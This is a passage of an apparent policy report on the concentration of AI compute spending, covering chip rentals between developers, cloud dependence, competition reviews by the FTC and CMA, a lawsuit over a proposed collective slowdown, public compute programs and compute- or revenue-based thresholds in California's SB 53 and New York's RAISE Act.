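SpaceX now rents much of its computing power to competitors. IT之家 reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available in December 2026, and that Google is paying $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Together, these payments come to roughly $48 billion a year. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the rentals already bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, although IT之家 attributes that share to the whole AI division.

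According to Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, Musk told his staff that what each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores, and that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or have to rent them out. Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that earns less than a dollar for each dollar it spends on compute would do better to rent its chips to Anthropic. When chips are scarce, such deals move computing power from weaker developers to stronger ones without a merger.

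The rental market for data centers makes entry less risky. SpaceX could find tenants, so much of what it spent on data centers was not a sunk cost. A newcomer that buys chips and fails can recover part of that money, at least while rents are high, but it cannot recover what it spent on research.

Meta has spent even more and has not led either. Its capital spending was $108 billion in the year to September 2026, and at the end of 2025 its AI laboratory used 84% as much compute as Anthropic. In November 2024 its Llama 3.1 model scored 1,267 on the same leaderboard, against 1,340 for OpenAI's best. By the leaderboard's formula, people would have preferred OpenAI's answer about 60% of the time. Korinek and Vipra think Meta gave its early models away because it had started late and the models were not good enough to sell.

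Meta can keep competing because advertising revenue pays for its research. A company that depended on selling models could not continue for long with such results. Rich parent companies may therefore keep the number of frontier developers higher than the market for models alone would support.

### Renting from competitors

A developer without its own data centers depends on companies that may compete for the same customers or even want it to fail. In the confidential draft of its prospectus, Anthropic complained that its cloud partners offered it less capacity than it wanted and increasingly saw it as a competitor. In the public version, it warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. The three companies could also learn about Anthropic's plans from what it orders.

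In 2024, Korinek and Vipra saw the same danger for OpenAI. Microsoft was then its exclusive cloud provider and was starting to build competing models, so it could have used its position to hold OpenAI back.

Deliberate obstruction is hard to tell from an ordinary shortage. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, reports that Anthropic ran so short of capacity that it counted usage at busy hours more heavily against subscribers' limits. Its suppliers may have had no more to sell, and they also have good reasons to keep supplying it. If Google cut Anthropic off, it would lose up to $111 billion of promised payments, and Anthropic's customers might go to OpenAI instead of Google.

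The shortage pushed Anthropic to rent computing power from another competitor, SpaceX. The rent will be $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is nearly as much as Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026. Once the fixed terms end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk has called the arrangement short-term and said he might take the capacity back. If he did, Anthropic would have three months to replace a very large part of its computing power.

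Anthropic protects itself by using several suppliers. It has spent years on software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can shift work elsewhere if one supplier fails it. Anthropic Direct should also reduce its dependence on these suppliers, though Google and Amazon may help finance it. A new developer would lack such software and have much less to offer a supplier, so dependence on cloud companies is probably a greater obstacle for newcomers than for Anthropic.

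### Would AI-run research widen the lead?

Trailing developers keep up partly because everyone's research moves at a similar speed. Korinek and Vipra point out that this could change if AI ran the research. The developer with the best models would speed up its own research most, and unless progress became harder just as quickly, its lead could grow until nobody could compete with it.

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, and AI doubles the speed of the leader's research. If the follower's research stays at the old speed, the leader makes 24 months of ordinary progress in a year and the follower makes 12. The follower would then need 16 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current position. But if the follower gets the same help four months after the leader, it soon moves just as fast and remains four months behind. The gap between their models' capabilities is then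 twice as large as it was at the start, because each month brings twice as much progress.

The outcome depends on whether followers can get the same help, and at present they can buy much of it. In August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of inference a day, at the prices customers pay. A follower with 100 researchers could buy that much for each of them for about $15 million a year, roughly a tenth of MiniMax's research compute budget for 2025. The leaders could stop selling their best research models to competitors, as Anthropic did with xAI, but xAI's use of personal accounts shows that such a ban is hard to enforce. Followers would find it much harder to copy a leader that kept its best models entirely to itself.

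So far, little evidence suggests that the leading developers' advantage is growing. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, yet OpenAI's best model matched Anthropic's in October 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail rose only from three months to four, and Raschka's latest estimate, which uses a different measure, is near three months.

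The clearest evidence of a widening lead would be that both open-weight models and the other closed developers were falling more months behind the leader on tests that nobody could prepare for. A larger gap in scores would not be enough, since faster progress by everyone would also produce one. The fixed-compute comparisons that Davidson proposes would also help, because a leader may pull ahead simply by renting more chips. All of these comparisons use released models, so they would miss a developer that had pulled ahead but kept its best work inside the company.

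## How are governments responding to the scale and concentration of spending?

No government limits how much a company may spend on AI. Competition authorities have instead examined the deals between cloud companies and developers, and several governments are paying for their own computing power. California and New York have also imposed safety requirements on the largest developers.

### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

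In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the FTC's technology staff, describes the terms of these partnerships. It cites public reports that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic, respectively.

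The investors received shares and some rights to the developers' revenue. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investors' cloud services, which lowers the investors' risk. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion and the developer must spend $700 million of it on the company's cloud services, which cost $400 million to provide. The company makes $300 million on those services, so if the developer then fails, the company has lost $700 million rather than $1 billion.

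FTC staff worried that cloud companies might offer less computing power to developers they had not invested in, and that contracts and technical barriers would make it hard for developers to change suppliers. A cloud company could also use what it learned about its partner's models, finances and customers to build competing products. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported the staff's report only in part, and President Trump made Ferguson the agency's chairman three days later.

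The FTC staff's concern about switching has since become more important. Contracts described in Anthropic's draft prospectus commit it to paying Google about 44 times, and Amazon about 14 times, the investment the FTC counted from each. Both companies have invested more since the FTC's count, but Anthropic's dependence on them now comes mainly from purchase contracts, so an inquiry limited to shareholdings would miss most of it.

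ChatGPT subscribers have also sued Microsoft. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), they allege that its agreement with OpenAI restrained competition and inflated ChatGPT's prices. They claim that OpenAI charged 100 to 200 times as much per token as its competitors during a price war in February 2025.

### The UK's reviews

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed five partnerships, which the law firm Weil lists as Microsoft's with OpenAI, Mistral AI and Inflection AI, and Amazon's and Alphabet's with Anthropic. The CMA can investigate a deal as a merger only if it changes who controls a company, so it could not examine the largest partnerships in depth.

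In March 2025, after 15 months, the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) concluded that the partnership did not qualify for investigation because Microsoft had not moved from "material influence" over OpenAI to actual control. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned that the decision was only about jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

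Anthropic's deals fell outside the rules partly because the company was still small in Britain. The East Anglian Daily Times reports that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed the £70 million threshold and that Google could not materially influence its commercial policy. Amazon's investment also did not meet the size tests, according to ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*. If Britain provides even 1% of Anthropic's current revenue, the company's UK turnover is now several times the threshold. But the CMA would still have to show that a supplier had gained influence over Anthropic, and a contract to buy computing power may not count as influence.

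The CMA can also act without a merger, by giving a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then setting rules for its conduct. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2023), which ended in July 2025, recommended that it consider this status for Microsoft and Amazon in cloud computing. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to open those cases for now, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) calls a surprise. The CMA cited the two companies' progress on the fees customers pay to move data out of a cloud and on making different clouds work together.

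The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a case on Microsoft's business software, and in October 2026 proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that area. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) adds that Microsoft and Amazon could do more to improve choice in cloud computing. Lower data transfer fees should help an ordinary business change suppliers, but they would do little for an AI developer that has committed to pay for computing power until 2036 whether or not it uses it.

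### The suit over slowing down

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the case centers on events of September 12, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with his proposals. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

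*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own. They trace the collective restraint to a statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July. The signatories described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

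To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because competitors may legally reach the same decision separately. The companies' spending shows no sign of one. Amazon and Meta forecast higher 2026 capital spending in October than they had at the start of the year, and Anthropic's purchase commitments kept growing. This is weak evidence against an agreement, since companies could train new models more slowly and still use their data centers' full capacity to serve paying customers.

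Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for an exemption, but Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

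An antitrust waiver would give companies more certainty about what they may discuss. Its effect on competition would depend on how narrow it is. Companies could share a method for detecting a dangerous model without reducing competition, but agreeing on how much computing power each may use for training would directly limit what they produce.

### Does having fewer companies help?

A small number of developers makes a safety agreement easier to keep, but it makes a cartel easier to keep for the same reason. Suppose *n* equal companies share a profit of $1 billion a year as long as they all keep an agreement. A company that breaks it takes the whole $1 billion for one year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Let *d* be what a dollar next year is worth to a company today. Keeping the agreement pays if:

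*d* ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ *n*

The minimum *d* is 0.5 with two companies, 0.8 with five, and 0.95 with twenty. The formula is the same whether the companies have agreed to test their models for longer or to charge higher prices. Even among very few companies, an agreement will fail if *d* is too low. A developer that expects to win a permanent lead by racing ahead has a low *d* because it has little reason to care about next year's share of the profits.

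The pattern of spending also makes a safety agreement harder in two ways. Most of the world's AI compute is outside the five frontier developers, and the best open-weight models are only months behind theirs, so others might catch up if the leaders alone stopped for a year. The leaders would also struggle to check on one another, because nobody can tell from outside whether a data center is training a new model or serving customers.

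People who fear collusion can point out that slowing down saves developers money. If every leading developer agreed to halve its research, Anthropic would save nearly $10 billion a year at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, without falling behind the others. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the developers had agreed for the sake of safety or profit.

The largest technology companies also have existing businesses to protect. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* argues that the companies in line to profit from AI have the incentive and the capacity to keep it from disrupting what they already sell. It compares this with Microsoft's attempt in the 1990s to protect its operating system from Netscape's web browser. A government that took part in the safety talks, or at least saw what the companies had agreed, would have a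 better chance of noticing such motives. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, similarly warns against leaving AI safety to private agreements between for-profit companies.

### Public computing power

The European Union plans up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centers that would serve researchers, public bodies and businesses. It hopes to raise €30 billion, or about $34 billion according to DW (2026). The table compares this and other public programs with the four largest hyperscalers' capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, which averaged about $2.3 billion a day.

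| Program | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, public and private money | $34 billion | 15 days |
| EU gigafactories, EU money firmly committed | about $1.1 billion | 12 hours |
| US National AI Research Resource, as proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | 27 hours |
| IndiaAI Mission | about $1.25 billion over five years | 13 hours |

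Most of the European money is not yet certain. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) puts the public share at up to €10 billion, with the other €20 billion expected from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The rest of the EU's contribution depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

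The law behind the program, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the capital spending on a site's computing infrastructure. The host countries must pay at least as much as the EU, and the companies that build the site cover the remaining investment and all the running costs. If the countries only match the EU, public money covers 34% of the capital spending, and the public gets a proportional share of the computing time. Public bodies and small companies' innovation projects can use the EU's part of that time for free.

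*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as an "anchor customer", whose promised purchases should make the sites less risky for investors. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, planned to choose the builders in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. It has since postponed the deadline for part of the tender to February 2027 because some member states had not finished their budget procedures, according to *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The sites are therefore unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

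The gigafactory plan requires at least 100,000 AI chips at each of three sites and at least 75,000 at each of the other four, or at least 600,000 in all. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, roughly the figure for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, that minimum equals 1.5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was using more than that at the end of 2025. If purchases keep growing at the recent rate, the world could have about 345 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. The gigafactories would have less than 2% of that total, even if their chips were four times as fast as assumed.

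The gigafactories would still be large enough to train a strong model. At 30% utilization, a site with 100,000 of these chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 16 days, or in about 46 days using only the public third of its capacity. A European developer would find it harder to pay for the experiments that come before such a run and to hire people who know how to do them. The chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), so the program also leaves chip design as concentrated as before.

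The US program, the National AI Research Resource, is for universities and other researchers rather than companies that want to compete with OpenAI. A government task force recommended $2.6 billion for it in January 2023. The National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot a year later, with companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donating some of the computing time. The program can help academics test and study existing models, but it relies partly on the companies whose dominance it is meant to offset.

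India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The program aims to provide at least 10,000 AI chips and pays for data, training and startups. By comparison, a single data center, SpaceX's Colossus 1, has the computing power of about 280,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Laws that apply only to large developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage the risks of their most capable models and to report serious safety incidents. Under both laws, the size of the training run determines which models are covered, and the company's revenue determines which developers have the heaviest duties. New York's legislature first passed a version whose criteria were based partly on spending, then replaced it.

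| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | RAISE Act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million |
| Size of company | revenue over $500 million a year | revenue over $500 million a year | over $100 million spent on training such models |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
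| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | replaced before taking effect |

The revenue test separates today's leaders from their followers fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic each had revenue of several billion dollars in 2025, while MiniMax and Z.ai each had far less than $500 million. SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so the law covers the AI divisions of Meta and SpaceX because of Meta's advertising revenue and SpaceX's other businesses. But a startup with $5 billion from investors and no customers would be exempt from the heaviest duties, however capable its models were.

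The compute test is weaker. SB 53 counts the original training run and later changes to the model, such as reinforcement learning, but not the experiments that made the run possible. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer operations than the law's threshold of 10^26. Anthropic is still covered if any of its models exceeds the threshold, but models below it do not need the report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model.

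A fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate every year. If algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, in two years a developer could use only 2.8×10^24 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. Cheaper computing would also lower the cost of a run of 10^26 operations from about $190 million to about $90 million over the same period. The threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models while applying to companies with smaller budgets. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

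### Thresholds based on spending

A law could instead apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research in a year. Denain and Wu note that discussions of compute thresholds often consider only the final training run. They estimate that a company spending $190 million on final runs may be spending between $800 million and $2 billion on research compute.

A rule for developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research compute would have first covered OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai spent less than a quarter of that amount. A developer could not avoid the rule by splitting its work into several smaller runs, or by finding a more efficient algorithm and spending the savings on more research. The rule would also cover a company that used its best models only internally and earned no revenue from them.

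Such a threshold would be harder to apply at Google and Meta, which do not report AI research separately. Regulators would need rules for valuing research that a company runs on its own chips, since it pays no rent for them. Companies near the threshold could also classify some research as serving customers. Auditors would need access to internal records to check this.

A spending threshold would also miss companies that copy the leaders cheaply. Z.ai's models are only months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, and a low development cost doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The first version of the RAISE Act tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A law that used spending to identify the leading developers would need a similar rule for companies that copy them, or a test of what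 those companies' models can do.
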